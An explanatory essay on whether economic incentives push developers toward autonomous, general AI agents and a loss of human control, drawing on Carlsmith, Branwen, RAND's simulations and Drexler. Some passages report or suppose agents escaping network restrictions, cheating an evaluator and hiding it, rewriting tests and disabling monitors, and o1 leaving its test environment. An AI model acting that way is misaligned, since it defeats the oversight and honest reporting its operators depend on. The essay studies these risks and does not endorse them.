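# Economic incentives to build goal-directed AI agents and the risk of losing control of them

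## What is a goal-directed agent, and what would losing control of one mean?

A goal-directed AI agent is a computer system that takes an objective from a person and chooses and carries out many steps toward it with little further direction. AI companies sell such agents for programming, research and office work. Some researchers argue that the prospect of profit pushes developers to build agents faster and less carefully than they otherwise would, which could end with AI systems nobody can correct or switch off. Others expect buyers, courts and the developers' own interest to keep agents under control, since an agent that ignores its owner is a bad product. The dispute is partly economic and partly technical, and much of it depends on a few terms that people use in different senses.

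A programmer at a company whose billing software sometimes charges customers twice can copy the suspect code into an AI system and ask what is wrong with it. The system returns a corrected version. The programmer reads it, decides whether to believe it, tests it, installs it and, if customers are still charged twice, works out where to look next. An AI system used this way is a tool. It gives an answer or performs a bounded operation, and a person makes the decisions and takes any further action.

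The same programmer could instead write one line asking an AI system to find out why customers pay twice and fix it. The system searches the code, reads the payment logs, reproduces the fault, edits three files, runs the tests, finds that one now fails, undoes part of its work and tries another repair. It stops when the tests pass, and perhaps installs the result itself. A system that works this way is an agent. The underlying AI model may be identical in both cases, but the cases differ in who picks the next step and how much of the company's computer systems the AI can use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, distinguishes a system's access, such as an internet connection or cloud computing, from its permissions, such as authority to run code or make payments. An agent that repairs billing software needs a fair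 amount of both.

A collection of tools can together form an agent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, an analysis from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) imagines automating a chief executive's strategic planning with several separate systems. One predicts a plan's effect on earnings, another generates plans that the predictor will rate highly, a third estimates whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks. The combined system pursues higher earnings even though no single component does. A person could do one of these jobs and act as a check, but Carlsmith adds that having a human in that role may make no difference if their work does not constrain what the whole system does. A programmer who approves every repair without reading it is in roughly that position.

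### Autonomy and generality

Autonomy is how much a system does without being asked, and generality is how many kinds of task it can handle. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate components of agency, along with the complexity of the goals a system pursues.

A route planner on a phone has little autonomy and a narrow use. It works out a route when someone asks and leaves the driving to them. A driverless car is highly autonomous but very narrow, since it makes its own decisions for a whole trip but can only drive. A chatbot is general but not very autonomous. It can explain a tax rule, translate a poem or correct some code, and then it waits for the next message.

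The coding agents of 2026 are highly autonomous. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December, agents often finished jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their generality is harder to judge. Software is a single trade, but most other trades now depend on it, and the model inside a coding agent can usually also draft a contract or analyse a spreadsheet.

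The argument about losing control concerns systems that are both highly autonomous and highly general. Such systems are "broadly goal-directed", meaning they can pursue goals by planning across many domains and over long stretches of work. Evidence about autonomy is easily mistaken for evidence about generality, and vice versa. Driverless cars show that people will pay for autonomy within one task, but this is weak evidence of demand for an agent that does everything. Chatbots show a large demand for generality, but in systems that mostly took no action.

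Both scales describe a system from the outside. Carlsmith wanted terms closer to what happens inside it, and his definitions are now widely used. By *agentic planning* he means that a system makes plans for reaching some objective, using a model of how the world behaves, and then carries them out. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The system need not use any particular algorithm, as long as people can predict its behaviour by treating it as something that picks actions for their expected results. In some ways this is a low bar. The objective need not be permanent, the planning may last only as long as a task, and even a system that can only answer questions might qualify. A thermostat does not qualify, and neither does a text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request, because it is not using the plan to bring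 anything about.

An agentic planner may also have *strategic awareness*, meaning that its models of the world represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use this knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but models only the board. Driverless cars, as Carlsmith understood them in 2021, also plan, using a map and short-range predictions of traffic, but these aren't detailed enough to represent the consequences of a shutdown.

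A coding agent clearly plans. It is less clear whether it is strategically aware, and the evidence is mixed on a related property, situational awareness (a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances). Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and found that the evidence weighed slightly against the property. The study with the strongest method found evidence against it, and the two positive studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. Their review covered older models and applied a stricter standard of measurement, which may explain much of the difference. Carlsmith lists the vagueness of concepts like these among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

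### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct important AI systems. Bengio and colleagues set a high threshold for it, describing scenarios in which one or more general-purpose systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes two forms of loss of control. In *active* loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine oversight, for instance by concealing what they do, disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. In *passive* loss of control, widespread adoption weakens human control because people come to rely too much on AI for decisions and other important functions of society. According to the previous edition (2025), this happens when people delegate decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful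 oversight, or when they stop checking systems because they trust them and aren't required to check.

The billing software can illustrate both. Suppose training has left the agent trying to pass tests, when its owners wanted correct bills. If it rewrites the tests, hides the change and disables the monitor that would have caught it, the owners are losing control in the active way. Now suppose the agent behaves well for five years. The company lets its programmers go, the agent rewrites the system many times, and eventually nobody on the staff can tell whether the bills are right or run the business without the agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) focuses on this second kind of case, and its examples include de-skilling and staff cuts. It puts more weight on what humans cannot do than on what the AIs can do.

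Most of the research is about active loss of control. The loss-of-control chapter in the 2026 Safety Report leaves passive scenarios mainly to a later chapter on human autonomy, and Uuk and colleagues exclude them from their assessment. This makes the research less useful for studying economic incentives, because competition encourages the passive form most directly. A firm that delegates more to AI than its rivals do may have lower costs.

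According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires a system with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The propensity could come from a person who instructs the system to escape control. The more common concern is misalignment, where a system's behaviour conflicts with what its developers, its users or society intend.

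Something like this has already happened, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up. Between May and July 2026, agents in cybersecurity training and evaluations at the AI company OpenAI got past network restrictions. They also communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

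By the Safety Report's definition, the 2026 incident was not a loss of control, since people did stop it. The press release for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses a looser definition that covers any case where people cannot depend on being able to steer an autonomous system, hold it within limits or halt it. The incident arguably met that definition for a time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and sets no condition about whether they can regain it. Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme that grades severity and persistence instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. It runs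 from mere deviation, through a "bounded" loss that does serious damage but that people can interrupt, to a "strict" loss that is both severe and lasting, which the 2026 incident clearly was not.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had all occurred together in a real system that summer. He also chairs the Safety Report, so the two bodies' closely matching lists of conditions do not independently confirm each other. The panel's brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but the panel does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that agents will stay controllable.

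### From incentives to lost control

Carlsmith explains how there can be an incentive to build AI systems that might escape control, even though nobody wants to buy one. If people will pay well for tables, and the only wood available, or the cheapest, is flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would pay as much or more for a table that did not burn. Similarly, a company that wants its billing fixed may not care whether the system that fixes it is an agent. It will still pay for an agent if agents are the most useful systems for the job or the cheapest to build, or if planning emerges in any system good enough to do the work.

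In Carlsmith's analogy, the flammable wood stands for agentic planning and strategic awareness. The incentive to use such wood depends on the state of the art, so it would weaken if someone found a cheap fireproof wood. Having these properties is also not the same as being on fire, and Carlsmith separately defends the premise that agents with them are hard to align.

The case that economic incentives lead to loss of control has four links:

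1. Agents are worth more to buyers than tools.
2. An agent that handles many kinds of task is worth more than a set of narrow systems.
3. Rivalry over that gain leads developers to spend less on safety and to move faster.
4. Less caution makes loss of control more likely.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Checking an agent's work could cost as much as the agent saves, in which case tools would do as well. Carlsmith writes that he would find it substantially comforting if agents turned out not to be uniquely useful. Agents could outcompete tools but stay narrow, as driverless cars have, because specialisation has its own benefits. Developers of general agents could compete fiercely and still be careful, if customers leave unsafe suppliers or a common rule binds every competitor. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, Bengio reported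 that the leading companies say they are locked in a race. They may well be, but a company has reason to say so either way, because a race helps it excuse its conduct. Even if developers do become less careful, this might add little risk, either because the abandoned precautions never did much or because the systems are too weak to escape careless owners.

Breaking one of the four links would not make control safe, because they describe only one route to losing it. People could lose control passively, without a race, if agents became good enough that people stopped checking them. A narrow agent that is very good at breaking into computers could also do great harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people deliberately release highly agentic systems, which a developer's safety budget might do nothing to prevent. The evidence for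 the four links has to come from different places: prices and productivity for the value of agents, the conduct of companies for the effects of rivalry, and experiments on AI systems for the effects of reduced caution.

People were disputing the first link before the technology existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of superhuman AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could and has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. He thought a tool with general intelligence was possible and "ought to be our default picture" of how such AI would work. A related proposal was the oracle, a powerful system confined to answering questions. As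 *can we evaluate the tool versus agent agi prediction* recounts, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that tool AI was not trivial and not obviously what developers should or would build. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued on economic grounds that tools would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents, so someone would build agents anyway. In a 2018 passage that Carlsmith quotes, Branwen allowed that regulation and the fear of disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

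## Why are agents worth more to buyers than tools?

A tool saves its user the work of producing an answer, and an agent also saves the work of reading the answer, acting on it and deciding what to ask next. While AI systems are slow, this extra saving is small because producing the answer takes most of the time. With a very fast system, the user's own work accounts for nearly all the time left to save.

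A rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. Let *h* be the share of a job left to a person, measured by the time it took before anyone used AI, and let *k* be how many times faster the AI does the rest. The whole job then speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose the repair to the billing software takes a programmer ten hours, including one hour of choosing what to try next and approving changes. An AI that works 100 times faster does the other nine hours' work in about five minutes. The programmer still needs the hour, so the repair takes about 65 minutes, which is about 9 times as fast as before. Doubling the AI's speed would save less than three more minutes. Cutting the programmer's part to six minutes would shorten the repair to about 11 minutes, about 50 times as fast as the original ten hours.

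The same cut is worth much less when the AI is slower:

| AI's speed on its share (k) | Speed-up if a person does 10% | Speed-up if a person does 1% | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 9.2 times |

If an AI doubles the speed of work, a buyer who gives up most of the supervision gains only about 9 percent more speed, and might reasonably keep supervising. If the AI is 1,000 times faster, keeping the supervision means losing almost nine-tenths of the available speed. The pressure to remove people therefore rises as AI improves, even if attitudes to delegation don't change.

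The formula counts only time and assumes a buyer can freely lower *h*. If the programmer spends that hour catching mistakes, cutting it to six minutes lets mistakes reach customers. How far *h* can fall depends on how reliable the AI is and how easily someone can check its work.

### Acting and learning

The best-known economic argument for agents is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which uses Amdahl's law. Branwen argues in the first half that agents are better at acting, and in the second that they are also better at learning and computing.

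The first half relies on cases where people slow a system down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading program's decisions, the program can never become more than twice as fast while the overseer remains, and a rival without an overseer will get to the trade first. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. By then the program would have done better without the person, even if the person had worked for free.

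Branwen adds that people who ask for advice really want the result it leads to. Someone who asks for driving directions wants to be at the destination and would happily skip the driving.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when faulty software placed unintended orders. Branwen finds this unsurprising, since no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people checking the software's orders before they reached the market.

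The second half makes the less obvious argument that a system that can choose its own data and steps gets more out of the same resources than one that can't. For example, a medical trial with a fixed design recruits every patient in the plan, while an adaptive one looks at the results as they arrive and can often stop after a fraction of that number. Branwen finds similar choices throughout modern AI. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute and when to consult a database. During training it can choose which examples to learn from, and another system can choose its architecture. Each of these choices has consequences, so developers can improve it with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error for a reward.

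Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act and just answer the question. As Branwen notes, this holds only if the agent has learned when acting does not help. The proof also leaves out the damage the agent does while learning.

The second half is weaker as an argument about what people will buy. Choosing which training examples to study is a very mild sort of agency, and a system could do it constantly while leaving every outside decision to a person. So Branwen has good grounds for saying that the best tools will have agent-like parts, but a buyer could still use such a system as a tool. Later events do support the essay's view of training methods. Branwen thought reinforcement learning was a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.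 Developers later trained language models on fixed collections of text first, and then used reinforcement learning to make them good at long tasks.

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect AI systems with agentic planning and strategic awareness. One is that such systems are useful, and this is the only reason that depends on what buyers want. Running a company or a research project means pursuing an objective while circumstances change, which is hard without planning and a fairly accurate understanding of how the world will respond. The other two reasons are that agents may be the cheapest systems to build with available training techniques, and that planning may arise as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. Both apply even if buyers would be just as happy with a tool.

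*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, takes a stronger view of the by-product. It argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, and that engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them. Its example is o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The example is suggestive, but OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning to solve hard problems, so it is weak evidence about systems trained purely to predict. If the by-product argument is right, though, a buyer's preference for tools offers limited protection, because a product sold as a tool could contain a planner.

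### RAND's two economies

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, estimates how much more agents would be worth than tools by comparing two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only ever assists people, while in "Agent World" it can replace them and agents can multiply.

Both economies start out identical, and they differ in what counts as labour:

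Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is how much work one agent does compared with one person. The exponent α, capital's share of output, is 0.35. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys and how many agents each unit of hardware can run. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can grow faster than the stock of hardware as computing gets cheaper.

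Technology improves through research, and each discovery makes the next one harder. In Tool World, AI makes every human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive, but the number of researchers can grow only if the population grows or a larger share of it works in research. In Agent World, agents do research themselves.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random each time. Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. By 2045, its GDP was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raises that average substantially. An economy growing at Agent World's median rate of 4.6 percent a year would be only about 1.7 times as large by 2045 as one growing at Tool World's 2.0 percent.

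Tools outperformed agents in about 2 percent of runs, by a tenth of a percentage point a year. In those runs, agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. The simulation results depended most on how many agents a unit of hardware can support. Sytsma used a thousandfold range for this number because there is so little evidence about it.

The gains also depended on the share of agents in the research workforce. Growth barely improved when that share was below a quarter, but when it was 90 percent or more, Agent World's growth advantage exceeded 25 percentage points a year by 2045. Amdahl's law follows the same pattern, with most of the gain coming when the last people leave the process.

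Sytsma estimates the gains from agents on the assumption that the safety problem is solved, and leaves out the cost of the transition. An agent in the model is always at least as productive as an average worker, although Sytsma notes that existing systems may fall short of that. Tool World grows more slowly largely because Sytsma defines it as an economy limited by its human population. Its tools are also weak, and after 20 years they have raised GDP by only 3 percent compared with an economy without AI. The simulations therefore can't test whether agents are necessary, and someone who expects much better tools could accept the model but reject its comparison of agents with tools.

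Sytsma also calculated that Tool World's safety would need to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to compensate for the growth lost up to 2045, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. Sytsma describes this as relatively modest when the alternative might be a catastrophe. But reaching self-replicating agents one year earlier was worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP in the median case. At American GDP, a company that captured a hundredth of that would make more than $150 billion, and it would not bear most of the harm if the safety assumption proved false.

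### What buyers and developers do now

Buyers have had the most opportunity to choose agents in programming, and they have spent heavily on them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in about $2.5 billion a year in February 2026 and more than $14 billion by June, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). The tracking firm TickerTrends estimated $15.1 billion by 10 August. Growth had slowed by then, while OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, was growing about four times as fast. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) describes a market that barely existed two years earlier, though some of that $34 billion probably went on assistants that only suggest code.

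Demand for agents looks much weaker outside coding. Business users of Claude who do not write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. They may want little more than a chatbot, or agents may not yet be good enough at their work.

OpenAI's employees are free to use either a chatbot or an agent. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the average employee got less than 10 percent of their AI output from Codex, the company's agent, in August 2025. By June 2026 the figure was over 85 percent, and Codex was the main AI tool in every department, including legal and recruiting. These shares overstate how much of the work goes to agents, because OpenAI measures output in tokens, the fragments of text a model produces, and agents produce a lot of them. But the same bias was present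 in 2025, so it can't easily explain such a large shift. Paying customers also moved toward agents. In May 2026, about 70 percent of a sample of individual Codex users gave it at least one task that an AI model estimated would take a person more than an hour.

The heaviest known users are OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company put the figure at $2,400 for October. The increase fits the finding in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At the October rate, usage would come to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, but it could have used the same computing power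 for something else. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answer deserves less weight than the usage figures.

The agents these researchers rely on still fail often. In October they completed 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, without human intervention. On tasks of four to eight hours, their completion rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts that success rate with a 75 percent failure rate on code for inference (running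 a finished model).

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. If a failed attempt is worthless and the user catches every failure, delegating saves time if writing the request and checking the result take less than the success rate multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task. For a three-hour task and a 46 percent success rate, the limit is about 83 minutes. At 25 percent, it falls to 45 minutes, and carefully checking difficult code could easily take that long.

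Savings on a task may not turn into finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. This let them compare three generations of these tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish.

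Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or recorded code changes, by about 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the total rise to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases, or versions packaged for users, by 30 percent. Autocomplete and interactive agents seem to explain nearly all of the rise in releases, so the move to full autonomy added a lot of code but apparently few releases. In the four app marketplaces studied, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

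Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to how poorly AI output substitutes for human effort at the next stage, such as review. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, is very low, at 0.25. At that elasticity, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise the next stage's output by only about 26 percent if the two inputs matter equally at the start. Sytsma's Agent World instead assumes that agents and people are perfect substitutes, and Sytsma accepts that growth would probably be much lower if they were complements.

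I think these results partly support the conclusion that agents are worth less than their sales suggest, although the data leave out software that companies write for internal use, where much of the spending on agents may go. But the results also show why a firm might want more autonomy. A company whose reviewers can't keep up with its coding agents can buy fewer agents or let agents do the reviewing. If review is mostly routine, letting agents do it pays well. If review is there to catch serious mistakes by the agents, the company would be removing the step that made them usable. Neither choice gives customers more time to try new apps.

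### The case for tools

The most developed proposal for doing without agents is the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and co-authors describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its world model would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate the probability of each. Its inference system would then answer questions by weighing those theories together, giving a probability instead of a confident reply. Training would reward the system for accuracy and never for the consequences of its answers, so it should have no incentive to steer its readers.

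The owner of the billing software could ask such a system how likely it is that a particular line of code causes the double charges, and how likely a proposed repair is to break something else. A person would still make the repair. Bengio and his co-authors expect this kind of understanding to be very valuable in science, where a system could generate hypotheses and identify the experiments that would best distinguish between them. They also propose using it as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. It would then be sold alongside agents, so buyers would not have to give up what they like about them.

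The Scientist AI proposal challenges the second half of Branwen's argument more than the first, because it assumes that a system can become extremely good at understanding the world without being trained to pursue goals in it. But the 2025 paper is a research plan, and it doesn't show that a Scientist AI could match the agents that companies already sell.

Max Tegmark, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. In Sytsma's summary, he argues more broadly that controllable tools could bring transformative advances in health care, climate and development without the existential risks of unbounded general AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, objects to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of the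 three. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can speed up medical research without being able to do anything else.

Aguirre also argues that much of the commercial appeal of the full combination is that it could replace workers instead of helping them. If so, part of the buyer's gain from an agent is money that would otherwise have been paid in wages. The buyer's gain is then larger than the gain to society, so strong sales would not show that people in general are better off with agents than with good tools.

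Buyers also have a more self-interested reason to prefer tools, because agents are unreliable and their errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and never notices a mistake, has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without one. Real agents catch some of their errors, but a person who checks each step can stop an error before later work depends on it. OpenAI found that more than half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Delegation can also take more effort than it saves. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which agentic tools made experienced developers 19 percent less productive, although agents have improved a great deal since, and other studies found gains of 35 to 40 percent.

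The main reply to this is that a good enough adviser is easy to turn into an agent. Karnofsky's description of a tool, which *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes, shows how little work that might take. He described a tool as software that calculates which action would best achieve some result and then summarises the calculation for the user. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky found it reassuring that programmers can separate the two steps, since they can always choose the summary. But that separation also lets anyone with access to the software replace the summary with the action.

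This happened quickly with language models. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer published Auto-GPT, a program that prompted the model for a next step, carried it out, fed the result back and repeated the process. The blog post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a powerful tool is itself an especially effective resource for its owner. If the owner asks for the best plan to reach a difficult goal, that plan will often be to let the AI carry it out.

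Turning a model into an agent was difficult, at least in 2023. Auto-GPT often repeated steps without making progress, because a model trained to give single answers does poorly on long tasks. Developers have since trained models specifically for long tasks, with much better results. A strong adviser of the kind Bengio and his co-authors describe might need less of that training, since it could predict at each step which action was most likely to work. Its makers could refuse to connect it to anything, but they couldn't stop a competitor from connecting a similar one. Aguirre accepts this, and he wants legal limits on highly autonomous general systems because he doesn't expect buyers to choose tools on their own.

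## Why build one general system when narrow ones could do the work?

A company that prefers an agent to a tool could still buy a different agent for each job. One could repair billing software and another could answer customers' letters. Neither would be broadly goal-directed, and each would be easier to test than one system that did both. Whether companies end up with many narrow agents or a general one depends partly on what each costs and partly on whether work divides into pieces that a narrow agent can handle.

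### The cost of covering many tasks

Suppose a developer wants to sell AI for *T* different tasks. Training one general model costs *G*, and adapting it to each task costs a further *a*. A narrow model costs *N* for each task. If both kinds of model cost the same to run, the totals are:

general model: G + aT

narrow models: NT

The general model is cheaper when T is greater than G/(N − a). If G is $1,000 million, N is $20 million and a is $1 million, the threshold is 52.6, so the general model is cheaper for 53 or more tasks.

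| Number of tasks | General model ($ million) | Narrow models ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 200 |
| 52 | 1,052 | 1,040 |
| 53 | 1,053 | 1,060 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

Economists call this an economy of scope, meaning that producing several things together costs less than producing them separately. The 53 tasks can come from different customers. The company with the billing fault has only one, but the developer can sell the same model to thousands of companies and charge each a small share of G.

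*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay on the economics of general models, uses a more extreme example. Automating a task costs $1 trillion from scratch, or $1 billion if someone has already spent $999 billion on a general model. Building the general model first costs the same in total for one task and about half as much for two. Companies in such a world would go very quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much of the work of automating one task can be reused for others, which is 99.9 percent in this example.

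Running costs can reverse the comparison. Suppose the general model costs one cent more per use because it is larger. If customers use it a billion times for each task, this adds $10 million per task, more than half of the $19 million that the general model saved. The break-even point rises from 53 tasks to 112. At 1.9 billion uses per task, the extra cost cancels the saving, and the general model never breaks even, however many tasks it covers. A popular translation service could easily reach that many uses.

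Once a general model exists, though, it also makes narrow models cheaper. A developer can use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the large one on a single task. If distillation costs $3 million and adapting the large model costs $1 million, saving one cent per use recovers the extra $2 million after 200 million uses. The essay therefore predicts that developers will compress models as far as each task allows. Translation could run on a much smaller model than the work of a chief executive, where extra generality might be worth almost any running cost.

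The formula leaves out tasks for which nobody would pay N. For example, a physicist might need an unusual calculation done once. No company would train a separate model for it, and there would be very little data to train one on. Carlsmith thinks most useful tasks may have little training data. The best way to automate them could be a system that has learned broadly enough to pick up a new task from a few examples.

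A general agent can also carry a job from one department to another. After fixing a billing fault that charged customers twice, a company still has to find those customers, refund them, correct its accounts and write to apologise. With narrow agents, a person or another program must pass the case along, and each agent receives only what its designers thought it would need. A single agent that did the whole job would still know why a customer was charged twice when it wrote the apology. But it would also need access to the code, the bank account and the customer records, a more dangerous combination than any one narrow agent would have.

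Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that agents could make firms broader too. Training in one domain may improve an agent's work in others, and the data it generates while working can improve every other copy in the firm. Agents might also make large organisations much cheaper to coordinate. In one model they cite, falling coordination costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries. But a firm that operates across many industries could still run thousands of narrow agents, so the transfer of skill between domains is the better argument for general ones. It gives a developer a reason to train one model on everything.

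### Drexler's alternative

The most detailed case against building broad agents comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. He starts from what people want AI to do for them, such as translating a document, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and calls each of these a service. No single service needs every ability, so customers as a whole need a way to get new services when they want them. Developing AI systems is itself a service, and AI can do more and more of it. A large enough collection of services could therefore automate any task, including the research that produces more services, without any one system having broad goals. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services" and counts it as a form of general intelligence.

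A service may have broad knowledge but perform only a narrow task. A translator could use psychology, history and chemistry, but it would apply them to the text it was given and then stop. If developers train it for efficiency as well as quality, they penalise any computation that does not improve the translation. Drexler similarly writes that well-optimised components of systems that develop AI "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

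Drexler applies this to curing cancer, a standard example of a goal that would be dangerous to give a powerful agent. An agent with no other instructions might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. But biomedical research consists of many tasks, and he sees no reason to give them all to one system. Some systems could model cells or plan experiments, and others could criticise the plans or compare competing proposals for funding. People would still oversee the clinical trials because the law requires it, and AI could help them do it well.

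Drexler accepts that the need for speed will push people to let AI make some decisions, as in financial trading. He doesn't expect the same for strategic decisions, where there is usually time to think. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and even a hurried executive can choose from a short list.

Drexler still thinks people will probably build broad agents unless someone actively prevents it, partly because many want to and partly because advanced services would make it easier. But he claims they will have little practical reason to do so.

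Ngo (2019) agrees in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that AI services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

One difficulty is that many jobs do not divide cleanly. Ngo uses his own essay as an example. While writing it, he had to hold in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he kept revising and which drew on much else he knew. It is unclear which service would hold that impression, or how it would pass it to the service that did the writing. An AI system could still have specialised parts, as a brain does. But Drexler's account requires each part to have a job that people understand, and Ngo expects systems that learn their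 own internal divisions to outperform systems divided up by people. He adds that if many services rely on the same underlying abilities, it will probably be cheaper to merge them, which is the economy of scope again.

Even when a job can be divided among narrow systems, someone has to connect them. Ten services can form 45 pairs, and fifty can form 1,225. Most pairs never need a direct connection, but a change to one service can still break others. The work of connecting systems was a stronger objection to narrow ones in 2019 than it is now. *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes a personal project that links Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and at least nine other services. With Claude Code, most of the work of connecting them took a weekend. A bank would need much more security and testing, but its programmers can use similar tools. However, Claude Code relies on a general model, so the project is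 weak evidence that narrow systems would be this easy to connect if general models didn't exist.

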